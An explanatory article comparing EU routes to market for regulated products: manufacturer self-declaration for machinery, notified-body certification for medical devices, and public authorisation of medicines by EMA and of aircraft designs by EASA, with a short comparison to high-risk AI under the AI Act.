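# Why some high-risk EU sectors require agency authorisation instead of self-declaration

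## Self-declaration, notified bodies and public authorisation

EU law provides three main ways to establish that a regulated product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Most goods, such as toys and lathes, go through self-declaration, in which the manufacturer checks its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For riskier goods, the manufacturer must first obtain a certificate from a notified body, a usually private certifier that a member state has designated and that the manufacturer chooses and pays. Medicines and aircraft require public premarket authorisation, which means a public authority must examine and approve them before they can be sold.

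Two EU agencies do much of the examining under that last rule. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs itself. The choice between the three routes now also matters for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the product-safety model, so most developers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own systems. Some researchers have proposed requiring licences for the most capable AI models instead.

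European law has required authorisation for medicines since 1965, twenty years before the Community settled on its method for ordinary goods, and national authorities were certifying aircraft designs long before EASA existed. Notified bodies have certified the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, since the first EU device laws, and the EU added a public check on some of that work after a series of implant scandals. These well-known sectors do not fit the common assumption that every sector began with self-declaration and that disasters then drove the dangerous ones towards agencies. Air traffic equipment does fit it, because it moved from manufacturers' declarations towards certification by EASA.

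### An ordinary machine under the New Approach

The method for ordinary goods, known as the New Approach, dates from 1985. Until then the Community had tried to write the technical detail of each product into legislation, which governments had to agree unanimously and which was often out of date by the time they did. The European Commission, in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), calls this the "Old Approach". Under the New Approach, law sets essential requirements, standards fill in the detail and the manufacturer takes responsibility for conformity. The EU updated the method in 2008 with the New Legislative Framework. Its main text, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), is a template of definitions, duties and procedures that lawmakers copy into the law for each product. The European Commission (2025) counts 30 legal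 acts that follow it. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) lists machinery, gas appliances, toys, pressure equipment and drones among the goods that carry the CE mark.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will govern, for example, a firm that makes a pillar drill for small workshops. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Until then, an older directive sets out much the same procedure for such a machine.

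The firm starts from the essential health and safety requirements in an annex to the law. These describe results: the operator must be able to stop the drill, moving parts must not catch a hand, and the machine must not tip over. They do not specify how thick the guard must be or where the stop button must go. Under the 2008 decision, such requirements have to be precise enough to bind the manufacturer and to allow an assessment even where no standard exists.

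Most firms turn to harmonised standards for the technical detail. European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request, and engineers from industry do most of the drafting. Using a standard is voluntary, but it brings a presumption of conformity. If a product follows the standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A firm that prefers its own solution must itself show that the solution meets those requirements.

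This arrangement depends on standards arriving in time. They take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed rules to cut that to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). If the standards organisations fail to deliver, some product laws let the Commission write its own "common specifications". *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes a June 2026 deal that extends this power to more laws. Industry had objected, and the deal lets the Commission act without first asking the standards organisations only as a last resort.

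The firm then assesses the risks, tests the drill and compiles a technical file with the drawings, calculations, test results and a list of the standards it applied. It must also ensure that every drill it makes matches the design in the file. The firm keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the first sale. Finally, the firm signs the EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

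In law, the CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets every applicable requirement, and the manufacturer accepts full responsibility for that, though shoppers sometimes mistake the mark for official approval. In 2008, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that the manufacturer is best placed to carry out the whole assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. This is a good argument about knowledge, but it doesn't address incentives, since the manufacturer who knows most about a weak safety guard would also have to pay for a better one.

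Once the drill complies with the Machinery Regulation, no member state may obstruct its sale on grounds that the regulation covers. Compliance itself gives the manufacturer the right to sell, without approval from any authority. An authority that insisted on checking every drill before it went on sale would be breaking EU law.

The state's remaining role is market surveillance, meaning checks on products already on the market. An authority can demand the technical file, test a drill, and order the firm to fix the fault, withdraw the drill from the supply chain or recall it from buyers. Only a small share of products is checked. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. That is about 46,000 products for a population of roughly 450 million. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 in 2022, because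 the number of parcels grew much faster than the number of checks. When authorities looked at toys and small electronics from four large online marketplaces in spring 2025, 55% broke the rules, and 84% proved dangerous in laboratory tests. Officials had picked those goods because they expected trouble, so the figures are weak evidence about the average drill. They do show that dangerous products can reach buyers under self-declaration when the manufacturer is far away and the buyer orders directly from abroad.

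Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) describes a draft Commission law that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. These measures would strengthen checks after sale but leave manufacturers' self-assessment in place.

### When a notified body must certify

The 2008 decision sets out assessment procedures, or "modules", from the least to the most stringent, from which lawmakers are to choose in proportion to the risk. The compliance guide ProductIP lists four for machinery. One is the self-declaration that the drill went through. Under type examination, a notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the manufacturer then guarantees that production matches it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the company's system for design, production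 and testing. Under unit verification, the notified body checks each machine individually, which suits one-off equipment.

Machinery law is unusually explicit about when a manufacturer's word stops being enough. The Commission first assesses how likely a category of machine is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, including how many people it could affect and whether they would recover. A serious inherent risk puts the category on a special list. It goes on the stricter part of that list, where a notified body is compulsory, if at least one further condition holds:

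- standards or common specifications covering the relevant requirements are lacking;
- similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain in the design;
- manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and market surveillance has not put this right;
- the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are themselves uncertain.

The European Parliament counts six categories in the stricter part of the list. The first is removable mechanical transmission devices, the spinning shafts that carry power from a tractor to a farm implement. The list as adopted in 2023 also includes safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Manufacturers of dangerous machines that meet none of the four conditions may still self-declare, provided they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. The need for an outside examiner therefore depends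 partly on whether adequate standards exist, and not only on how dangerous the machine is.

Where the law requires a notified body, the manufacturer may not attach the CE mark without that body's certificate, but still signs the declaration and carries full responsibility. The state is involved indirectly, through a public notifying authority in each country. This authority checks the notified body's competence and reports its designation to the Commission and the other member states through an online register, as the European Union Agency for Railways' *Notification* sets out. Other governments can object before the notified body starts work. After that, it may compete with other notified bodies for clients anywhere in the EU.

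This arrangement provides capacity and specialist knowledge without a large public agency, but notified bodies' performance has long been uneven. In 2008 the Parliament and Council admitted that the existing criteria had not ensured a uniformly high level of performance, and tightened them. In 2025 the Commission cited "inadequate practices of notified bodies" as one reason for revising the framework again.

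Notified bodies can also lack capacity. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has governed devices since May 2021, a manufacturer needs a notified body for all but the lowest-risk products, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) notes that very few notified bodies had been designated when the new rules took effect, which created bottlenecks and a risk of shortages. By December 2025, there were 51 designated bodies, and lawmakers had extended the transition periods to keep existing devices on the market.

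### When a public authority must authorise

Notified bodies and public authorities both act before a product is sold, but public authorisation differs because the right to sell comes from the authority's decision. A company cannot sell a new medicine, however well it has tested it, until an authority has approved its application. The authority can ask for more data, attach conditions or refuse. Its decision is an act of public power, which the company can challenge in court. Cars also need approval from a national authority before they go on sale.

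Authorities in different sectors can also examine different things. An inspector who opens the drill's technical file checks whether the drill is safe in the ways the law lists, not whether anyone needs another pillar drill. The authorities that assess a medicine weigh its benefits against its risks, and they can reject a product that is pure, stable and exactly as described because it does too little good for the harm it causes. EASA's assessment is closer to the drill inspection, because its type certificate is a finding that a design meets the safety rules set for it. But EASA makes that finding itself, and it also decides which detailed requirements apply to an unusual design.

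If a market surveillance authority does nothing about the drill, it stays on sale, whereas a medicine or an aircraft stays off the market if EMA or EASA does nothing. A slow notified body also keeps a product off the market, though the manufacturer can try another one. Self-declaration therefore tends to let some dangerous products through, while authorisation tends to hold some good ones back, and which mistake is worse depends on the product.

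The EU considered medicines and aircraft when it built its general framework. The European Parliament and Council's 2008 decision lists medicines, along with food and chemicals, among the sectors with comprehensive legal systems of their own. It places medical devices in a separate group of sectors that use the common framework with adaptations. The Machinery Regulation likewise excludes aeronautical products wherever aviation law already covers the same safety requirements.

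### Five questions for any regime

Procedures labelled "self-declaration" or "authorisation" vary considerably in who writes the test a product has to pass, who examines the product against it, who pays for the examination, who decides whether the product can go on the market, and what happens after approval, once people are using it. Here is how five kinds of product compare on these points, in outline. The entry for medicines describes the EU-wide procedure, and the entry for machinery describes a machine like the drill.

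| | Who writes the test | Who examines | Who pays | Who decides | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicines** | EU lawmakers; EMA, through scientific guidelines | EMA's committees, made up largely of national experts | The applicant, through fees to EMA | The Commission, on EMA's opinion | Companies and authorities track side effects; the Commission can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation |
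| **Aircraft** | EU lawmakers; EASA, through detailed specifications | EASA, relying partly on the applicant's own tests and engineers | The applicant, through fees to EASA | EASA | Operators and makers report faults; EASA can order repairs or suspend the certificate |
| **High-risk medical devices** | EU lawmakers; standards organisations; the Commission, through common specifications | A notified body; for some devices a public expert panel gives an opinion | The manufacturer, under contract with the notified body | The notified body | The notified body audits the maker; national authorities follow incidents and can restrict sales |
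| **Ordinary machinery** | EU lawmakers; standards organisations | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Market surveillance authorities make spot checks and can order a withdrawal or recall |
| **High-risk AI** | EU lawmakers; standards organisations | The developer for most uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and some products | The developer | The developer, or the notified body where the law requires one | The developer monitors the system and reports serious incidents; authorities can order fixes or withdrawal |

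The rules for high-risk AI are much closer to those for the drill than to those for the medicine, but the drill's maker can draw on decades of engineering standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amends the AI Act, acknowledges delays both in the standards for high-risk AI and in the national arrangements for conformity assessment. For machinery, a lack of standards is one of the grounds for sending a dangerous product to a notified body.

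Payment varies the least of the five columns. Notified bodies depend on fees from the companies they examine, as critics object, but applicants pay EMA and EASA as well. A device maker can choose among certifiers, whereas a drug company seeking an EU-wide authorisation cannot take its application from EMA to a quicker or more obliging competitor. If payment distorts the examination of devices, that choice is the more likely cause, and changing who collects the fee would not remove it.

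## How the EU authorises a medicine

European countries began to require permission for medicines because of thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal began selling without prescription in 1957. No West German authority had to assess its safety before it went on sale. Grünenthal advertised it as unusually safe, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The company withdrew it in November 1961, after the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to malformed limbs in newborn babies. By common estimates, it harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

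The United States already required permission before sale, and Frances Kelsey, the official who handled the thalidomide application there, repeatedly returned it as inadequate. She was first concerned about thin data and reports of nerve damage, not birth defects. But the drug stayed off sale while she waited for answers, so it harmed few American children. Checks after sale would have come too late for most affected families in Europe, because a woman who took the pill noticed nothing wrong for months and doctors needed four years to find the cause.

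In 1965 the European Economic Community, then six countries, adopted its first medicines directive. It barred companies from selling a branded medicine in a member state until that state's authority had authorised it. The authority had to refuse if the medicine was harmful, if the company had not shown that it worked, or if its composition was not as declared. Today's test of safety, efficacy and quality is still based on those grounds. But each country ran its own examination, and West Germany did not write a full authorisation requirement into its law until 1976.

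A joint procedure followed in 1987 for biotechnology and other advanced medicines. A committee of national experts gave an opinion on each medicine before any country decided, but the opinion was not binding, so governments could still reach different verdicts on the same evidence. A 1993 regulation replaced this arrangement with a central agency, now EMA, which opened in London in 1995 and moved to Amsterdam in 2019. Under the central procedure, one examination leads to one authorisation that is valid in every member state.

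Under the law in force since 2004, this route is compulsory for medicines made by biotechnology, for gene and cell therapies and for medicines for rare diseases. It is also compulsory for new active substances against certain illnesses, including cancer, diabetes, HIV and neurodegenerative disease. Companies may also use it for other innovative medicines. National authorities still authorise most generics, which are copies of older medicines. A company that wants to sell a generic in several countries can choose which authority leads the assessment.

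### Permission to experiment

A drug company needs permission for every trial in which it gives an unapproved medicine to people in the EU, so public control begins years before the company has a product to sell. The maker of a pillar drill, by contrast, can build and test prototypes without asking a product-safety authority.

Member states, not EMA, authorise clinical trials. EMA's *Human medicines*, a review of its work in 2025, describes the current system, in which a company or university can submit one application for up to 30 countries through a single online portal. One country leads the scientific assessment. Its assessors ask whether the laboratory and animal results justify the first dose, whether the likely benefits outweigh the risks to participants, and whether the trial is designed well enough to answer its question. Each country then checks local matters such as consent forms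 and the suitability of the hospitals. An ethics committee also reviews the trial and can block it in its own country. Since the portal opened in 2022, it has received nearly 13,000 initial applications, and member states have authorised more than 10,600 trials. The difference includes applications that authorities refused or were still assessing, and others that sponsors withdrew.

Trials usually start with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands as evidence accumulates. If serious harm appears, the authorities can suspend or stop a trial before many people have taken the medicine. However, a company may base its EU application on trials in other countries that no EU authority approved in advance, provided those trials met equivalent ethical standards.

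During this period companies can also ask EMA how to design their studies, for example which treatment to use as a comparison, how long to follow patients, or which measure of improvement would be convincing. EMA received 647 requests for such scientific advice in 2025. The advice does not bind either side, but a company that ignores it risks spending years on a trial that the assessors will not accept. EMA offers closer support for the most promising medicines through a scheme called PRIME, which admitted 16 of 56 candidates in 2025.

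### From dossier to decision

EMA recommends that companies meet with it about seven months before applying. The application is a dossier covering how the company makes the medicine, what the laboratory and animal studies found, and the results of every relevant human trial. It also includes a plan for managing known risks and a draft of the patient leaflet. EMA relies on the company's data rather than repeating the trials, though national inspectors can visit the factories and the hospitals where the trials took place.

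The members of the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use come mainly from the national medicines authorities. The committee appoints two of them, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, to lead the assessment, each with a team of assessors from a national authority. The second team provides a check on the first, and the rest of the committee comments on their work. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, this first round lasts up to 120 days and ends with a list of questions for the company.

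The clock then stops, generally for up to three months, while the company prepares its answers. The rapporteurs assess the answers, and by day 180 the committee lists the remaining issues. The clock may stop again. The committee must give its opinion within 210 days, not counting the stops.

These pauses account for much of the total time. The procedure took 421 days on average in 2025, from the start of the evaluation to the final decision. EMA may use up to 210 of those days and the Commission up to 67. If both kept to their limits, companies spent an average of at least 144 days answering questions. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that in 2022 the pauses took longer on average than the assessment. Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications* reports that some companies were applying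 with very early results in the hope of adding more during the pauses, and that EMA set out to discourage this.

The committee judges whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it, and it has no formula for doing so. A risk of serious infection may be acceptable in a drug for leukaemia but not in one for hay fever. The committee tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. It does not consider price, and a company need not show that its medicine is better than existing ones. National health systems decide later whether to pay for the medicine.

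A company that receives a negative opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination, in which the committee appoints new rapporteurs to reassess the same data. Re-examination can change the result. Rezurock, a treatment for patients whose transplanted cells attack their own organs, received a negative opinion in 2025 and a positive one after re-examination in January 2026.

EMA's opinion then goes to the Commission, which issues the decision because EU law limits the powers an agency can hold. The Commission has 67 days to decide and almost always follows the opinion.

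### After the medicine goes on sale

Even large trials can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, and they often exclude people who are frail or take several other drugs. EMA and the national authorities therefore keep collecting evidence after a medicine is authorised. Their shared database received over 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025, 64% of them from outside the European Economic Area. A report shows only that somebody suspected a link. EMA reviewed 1,201 potential warning signs that year, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, of which 26 led to changes in the information for doctors and patients. Companies must also submit regular reviews of each medicine's benefits and risks.

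The authorisation covers a specific product, how it is made and which patients it is for. A company that changes any of these must file a variation. Small changes need only a notification, but a new use requires another assessment and a new decision. In 2025 EMA's committee recommended 89 new uses for medicines already on sale.

The Commission can suspend or revoke an authorisation if a medicine's risks come to outweigh its benefits. It approved Oxbryta, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in 2022, mainly because the drug raised patients' haemoglobin. The committee had it suspended in September 2024. EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026) reports that in 2025 the committee recommended keeping the suspension because newer trials had found more sudden pain episodes and more deaths among patients who took the drug. The approval had relied on a blood measurement that did not predict how patients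 would fare. Requiring prior authorisation did not prevent that mistake, but the authorities could require further trials and take the drug off the market when the results came in.

### Approval on incomplete evidence

Some patients would die if they had to wait two or three years for a company to finish its trials. EU law allows conditional authorisation in such cases. The medicine must meet an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it now must outweigh the risk posed by the missing data. The company must also be likely to supply that data later. The authorisation lasts a year at a time, and the committee can check progress at each renewal. Eight medicines received a positive opinion on these terms in 2025, six of them for cancer.

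The committee must still conclude, from the evidence it has, that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it accepts more uncertainty about that conclusion. Approval under exceptional circumstances is a separate route for medicines whose full data may never exist, for example because too few people have the disease. Two medicines used this route in 2025.

The weakness of conditional authorisation is that the missing evidence may come late or disappoint, after patients and doctors have come to rely on the drug. Requiring more data is effective only if the authority is willing to act on a bad result. Translarna, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. Later studies did not confirm that it worked, but the Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025, after EMA's committee had issued repeated negative opinions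 and families had strongly opposed withdrawal.

### Why EMA refuses so few medicines

In 2025 EMA's committee gave 104 positive opinions and seven negative ones, and companies withdrew 22 applications. EMA's separate annual review counts 20 withdrawals before an opinion. Only about 6% of opinions were negative, which may make approval look automatic.

Most withdrawals, however, happened because the data were too weak to support approval, and a company that expects a refusal has good reason to withdraw before it becomes official. If withdrawals count as failures, about 22% of that year's applications failed. The positive opinions also include 41 biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, and 10 generics. These applications seldom fail because the committee already knows a lot about the originals. Excluding the copies leaves 53 positive opinions and raises the share of negative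 opinions to about 12%.

Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never win approval, and most of these are dropped before the company applies for authorisation, often because the trials show that they do not work or are unsafe. Companies know what evidence EMA expects, and many have asked it directly. A strict regulator with clear requirements might therefore refuse almost no applications, because companies would not spend money on hopeless ones, but a lax regulator would also refuse almost none. The refusal rate cannot distinguish the two, so what happens to borderline medicines is more informative.

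### A refusal in 2025: Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease that Translarna was meant to treat. Boys with Duchenne lack a working form of dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die young. In a single infusion, Elevidys uses a modified virus to carry a gene for a shortened dystrophin into the muscles. The American company Sarepta developed it, and Roche applied for EU authorisation. The committee issued a negative opinion on 24 July 2025, according to EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Elevidys (delandistrogene moxeparvovec)* (2025).

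The CHMP rejected Elevidys mainly because the pivotal trial, EMBARK, did not show an effect on movement after 12 months (Beaney, 2025, *CHMP rejects Elevidys in latest setback for Sarepta*). The trial compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. On a 34-point scale of movement, boys given Elevidys improved by 2.6 points and those given the placebo by 1.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

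Fierce Pharma's *Roche won't throw in the towel after DMD gene therapy Elevidys' rebuff* describes two replies from Roche. The company presented a subgroup of patients who seemed to respond better, but EMA concluded that the data did not demonstrate effectiveness in that group either. Roche also pointed to statistically significant improvements on secondary measures of movement. Regulators distrust such results when a trial has missed its main goal, because a trial with many measures is likely to show an improvement on some of them by chance. With ten independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one. The secondary results may still reflect a real effect, but they justify another trial more readily than an approval.

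The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged much the same evidence differently. It approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds in 2023 because the treatment produced the shortened protein, and widened the approval in 2024 even though EMBARK had missed its goal. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and the FDA then limited the drug to patients who can still walk. The deaths do not by themselves prove EMA's committee right, because it had objected to the lack of proven benefit. But without a proven benefit there is nothing to weigh against such a risk, and a gene therapy cannot be undone.

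The refusal harms families in a way that a later approval could not repair, because the muscle a boy loses while researchers gather better data does not grow back. If Elevidys slows the disease over several years, a 12-month trial may have been too short to show it. Sarepta accepted the decision, while Roche said it would keep working with EMA.

### The 2026 reform

In 2026, the EU rewrote the law behind this procedure through Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the package in September, Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, and the EU published both laws on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most provisions apply only from December 2028, so companies will seek authorisation under the old rules until then. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), by EPTRI,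 a European network for research into children's medicines, gives the legal details.

When negotiators agreed on the reform in December 2025, EMA listed the main changes to its work. The time limit for an assessment will fall from 210 to 180 days, and the five scientific committees for human medicines will be reduced to two, one for authorisation and one for safety. Authorisations will last indefinitely by default, whereas companies now have to renew them after five years. The Commission will also be able to set up "sandboxes", where companies can test innovative medicines that do not fit the ordinary rules, under adapted requirements and direct supervision.

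The shorter limit will save less time than it appears to. If companies take as long to answer questions as they did in 2025, removing 30 days would cut the average total time by about 7%. Better applications that raise fewer questions could save more, and EMA expects the smaller committee structure to free scientists to advise companies earlier. EPTRI welcomes several changes to the rules on children's medicines but warns that EMA could lose its dedicated, permanent specialists in that field through the merger.

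More medicines will have to go through the central procedure. The final compromise text of the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026) makes the procedure compulsory for priority antimicrobials and for any medicine with a new active substance, whatever illness it treats. Much of the detail is still to come, with more than 100 implementing measures in preparation at EU level, according to *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws*, a commentary by the lawyer Maarten Meulenbelt in Pharmaceutical Online.

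### Does EMA depend on the companies it examines?

In recent budgets, roughly nine-tenths of EMA's income has come from company fees. The agency passes part of its income on to the national authorities whose staff carry out the assessments. Critics argue that an agency funded this way will come to treat companies as customers.

The way companies pay limits that danger. EU law sets the fees, so EMA cannot bargain over them, and a company owes the fee whether the opinion is positive or negative. EMA therefore loses no money by refusing a medicine, although it would lose money if companies stopped developing them. Fees could still influence EMA indirectly, for example by making its managers care more about speed and good relations with applicants than they would in a tax-funded agency.

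Other safeguards address individual conflicts of interest. Committee members and experts must declare their interests, and EMA restricts or excludes those with ties to the company or its competitors. For rare diseases, this can exclude most of the people who understand the subject. The Council's text therefore allows an expert with a competing interest to submit observations before the assessment is final, but not to take part in the discussion or the decision. Staff rules also limit former officials' lobbying of their old colleagues, and EMA can forbid a departing employee from taking a particular job.

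It is hard to measure how much these safeguards change decisions, because no tax-funded counterpart to EMA judges the same applications. The courts do enforce the safeguards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, partly because an expert whom EMA consulted was leading research on a rival product. The applicant brought that case, and companies can readily challenge a refusal, but patients who suspect that industry ties led to a wrongful approval rarely have the right to sue. Court cases are therefore more likely to expose bias against a company than bias in its favour.

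Scientific advice creates a similar problem. An assessor who helped design a trial may find it hard to conclude later that the trial was inadequate. In 2019 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, suggested that EMA avoid, as far as possible, having experts who advised a company on a medicine lead the assessment of that medicine. Complete separation would be difficult for rare diseases, because the few specialists available may be needed for both jobs.

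## How EASA certifies an aircraft type

European governments were certifying aircraft decades before they required permission for medicines. An aircraft that flies abroad puts people in other countries at risk, so the Paris Convention of 1919 required every aircraft on an international flight to carry a certificate of airworthiness. The Chicago Convention, which 52 states signed in 1944, kept this requirement and still governs civil aviation. The state that registers an aircraft must issue its certificate or validate another state's. Other states must recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it meet the Convention's minimum standards.

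The Convention places this duty on states, so a manufacturer's declaration cannot meet it. Europe therefore never relied solely on airliner makers' declarations that their designs were safe. But a state can choose how much of the manufacturer's work to check, and that choice can matter more than who signs the certificate.

In 1970 several European authorities began writing common requirements, mainly for airliners that companies in different countries were building together. They later formed the Joint Aviation Authorities, which had shared rules but no binding power. Its joint inspection teams could examine a design once, but each country still issued its own certificate and could add conditions.

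The EU set up EASA through *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* (European Parliament and Council, 2002), partly to avoid certifying the same design at both national and European level (European Parliament, *Civil aviation*, 2002). EASA took over design certification in September 2003. Lawmakers replaced its founding law in 2008 and again in 2018, with Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. National authorities still issue the certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft, as they did when the European Commission (2005) described this division of work.

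### From application to certificate

EASA certifies aircraft under Part 21, an annex to a 2012 Commission regulation. The procedure starts with the company that designs the aircraft. The maker of an airliner must hold a design organisation approval, which EASA grants once the company has shown that it has the staff, procedures and internal checks to design aircraft safely. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, the company must have people who independently verify its evidence of compliance, and others who monitor whether the whole system works. The approval has no expiry date, but EASA audits the company and can revoke the approval. Makers of small aircraft can use lighter procedures.

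The company then applies for a type certificate, describing the design, its intended use and the project schedule. Applications are normally valid for five years for large aeroplanes and three years for most other products. A company that takes longer must meet more recent requirements, so it cannot certify a new aircraft against rules long out of date.

The certification basis is the list of requirements that the design must meet. The company proposes the list and EASA decides what it contains. Most of it comes from EASA's standing certification specifications, in the version that applied on the day of the application. If these do not cover a novel feature, an unconventional use or a danger found in similar aircraft, EASA must write special conditions for that design that provide the same level of safety as those specifications, according to EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*.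 In 2019, it wrote a special condition for small aircraft that take off vertically on several rotors, because neither its aeroplane nor its helicopter specifications fitted them. It has also been developing rules for AI in aircraft.

When a dangerous machine lacks an adequate standard, a notified body may have to judge it against broad essential requirements. EASA instead writes the missing requirement before anyone assesses the aircraft. This is more work for the authority, but both sides know in advance what the aircraft must meet.

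For each requirement, the company also proposes a means of compliance, such as a calculation, a simulation, a ground test or a test flight. EASA must accept the whole plan, called the certification programme, before the formal demonstration begins. This makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient test after seeing the results, much as a drug trial must name its main goal in advance. EASA can reopen the certification basis if the design changes or a test reveals an unexpected weakness.

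A prototype has to fly before the company can show that it complies. EASA's *GM to Subpart P* explains that a permit to fly allows this if the aircraft can fly safely under defined conditions, which might limit its speed or who may be on board. EASA often approves these conditions, but for certain aircraft an approved design organisation can set them and issue the permit itself. A drug company, by contrast, cannot authorise its own clinical trial. This may be partly because test crews are professionals who understand the risk, although people on the ground have not agreed to it.

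The company carries out most of the demonstration. Before each test, it must confirm that the part matches the design and that the instruments are suitable. If the aircraft uses a new type of turbine engine, the flight tests must include at least 300 hours of operation. According to EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, the agency may review any data and may witness or carry out any test. The company must also report unexpected difficulties that could change the risk assessment.

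At the end, the company signs a declaration that it has demonstrated compliance and has identified no feature that may make the aircraft unsafe. The second statement is necessary because an aircraft can meet every requirement and still have a danger that nobody thought to include in them. Unlike the declaration for a pillar drill, this one does not give the company the right to sell its product.

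For a large aircraft, the final phase usually starts about six months before the expected certification date. EASA's team can keep a list of open issues, sorted by seriousness. A failure to meet the certification basis blocks the certificate until the company corrects it or EASA accepts an equivalent solution, a deviation or a limit on the aircraft's use. Less serious issues can wait until after certification. EASA's *Certification Process for TC, RTC, STC, Changes, Repairs, ETSO Authorizations* (2025), an instruction for its staff, warns of heavy workloads and late surprises in this phase and tells experts to keep the applicant's deadlines in mind but stay focused on safety.

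### Changes and airworthiness directives

An airliner can stay in production for decades, and its maker keeps changing it. An approved company can classify each change as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. It may also gain the right to approve some major changes that closely resemble ones EASA has already approved for it. This right does not cover changes that need a new special condition, or critical parts where a single failure could be catastrophic.

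A very extensive redesign needs a new type certificate. If the redesign is less extensive, a company can have the new model certified as a change to an old type, and unchanged parts may meet older requirements. Boeing used the American version of this rule for the 737 MAX, which the US authority certified in 2017 as a development of an airliner from 1967.

If a danger appears in service, EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to inspect, repair or replace something by a deadline, or to stop flying. However, an aircraft that could not enter service without EASA's approval can, once certified, keep flying until EASA notices a problem and intervenes.

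### How EASA chooses what to check

An airliner can have millions of parts, and its maker may employ thousands of engineers. EASA has too few experts to repeat all their work, so it checks only some of it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* added a risk-based method for choosing what to check to Part 21. The company divides its certification programme into groups of related tests and documents. It then proposes how closely EASA should check each group, and EASA decides its "level of involvement".

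EASA first estimates how likely it is that the company has failed to meet a requirement without anyone noticing. This depends on three things:

- whether the item is novel for the industry, the company or EASA's own experts;
- whether it is complex, for example because the result depends on subjective judgement or sensitive assumptions;
- how well the company has performed in audits and earlier projects.

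EASA then considers how serious such a failure would be. An item is critical if, for instance, a fault in it could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if it noticeably affects the displays and alerts that pilots use. EASA combines these judgements into a risk class from 1 to 4. EASA's *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement* explains that the agency gave novelty and complexity no separate weights because it wanted a simple process.

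The table combines EASA's two scoring steps. In each cell, the first number is the risk class for a non-critical item and the second is the class for a critical one.

| Company's record | Neither novel nor complex | Either novel or complex | Both novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| **Medium** | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| **Low or unknown** | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

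In class 1, EASA does not verify the company's evidence. In class 2, it typically reviews a small part of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and takes part in some tests. In class 4, it also interprets test results in detail and takes part in many tests.

A company with a good record faces much less checking. EASA need not check even a critical item from a top-rated company if the item is familiar and simple, and the table alone never puts such a company in class 4. This directs scarce experts towards the companies most likely to make mistakes. However, a company's past performance may be a poor guide to how it will behave under new commercial pressure. EASA can therefore change a class if it records its reasons, and it samples project files when it audits the company. EASA must also be involved in some work whatever the class, including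 the first version of the flight manual.

Suppose a top-rated company wants to move a galley in an airliner, using attachments and calculations from earlier projects. If the change is minor, the company approves it without applying to EASA. If the change is major and falls outside the company's own approval rights, the company applies to EASA. The item is neither novel nor complex, and the likelihood of a hidden failure is very low, so it falls into class 1 and EASA checks none of the evidence.

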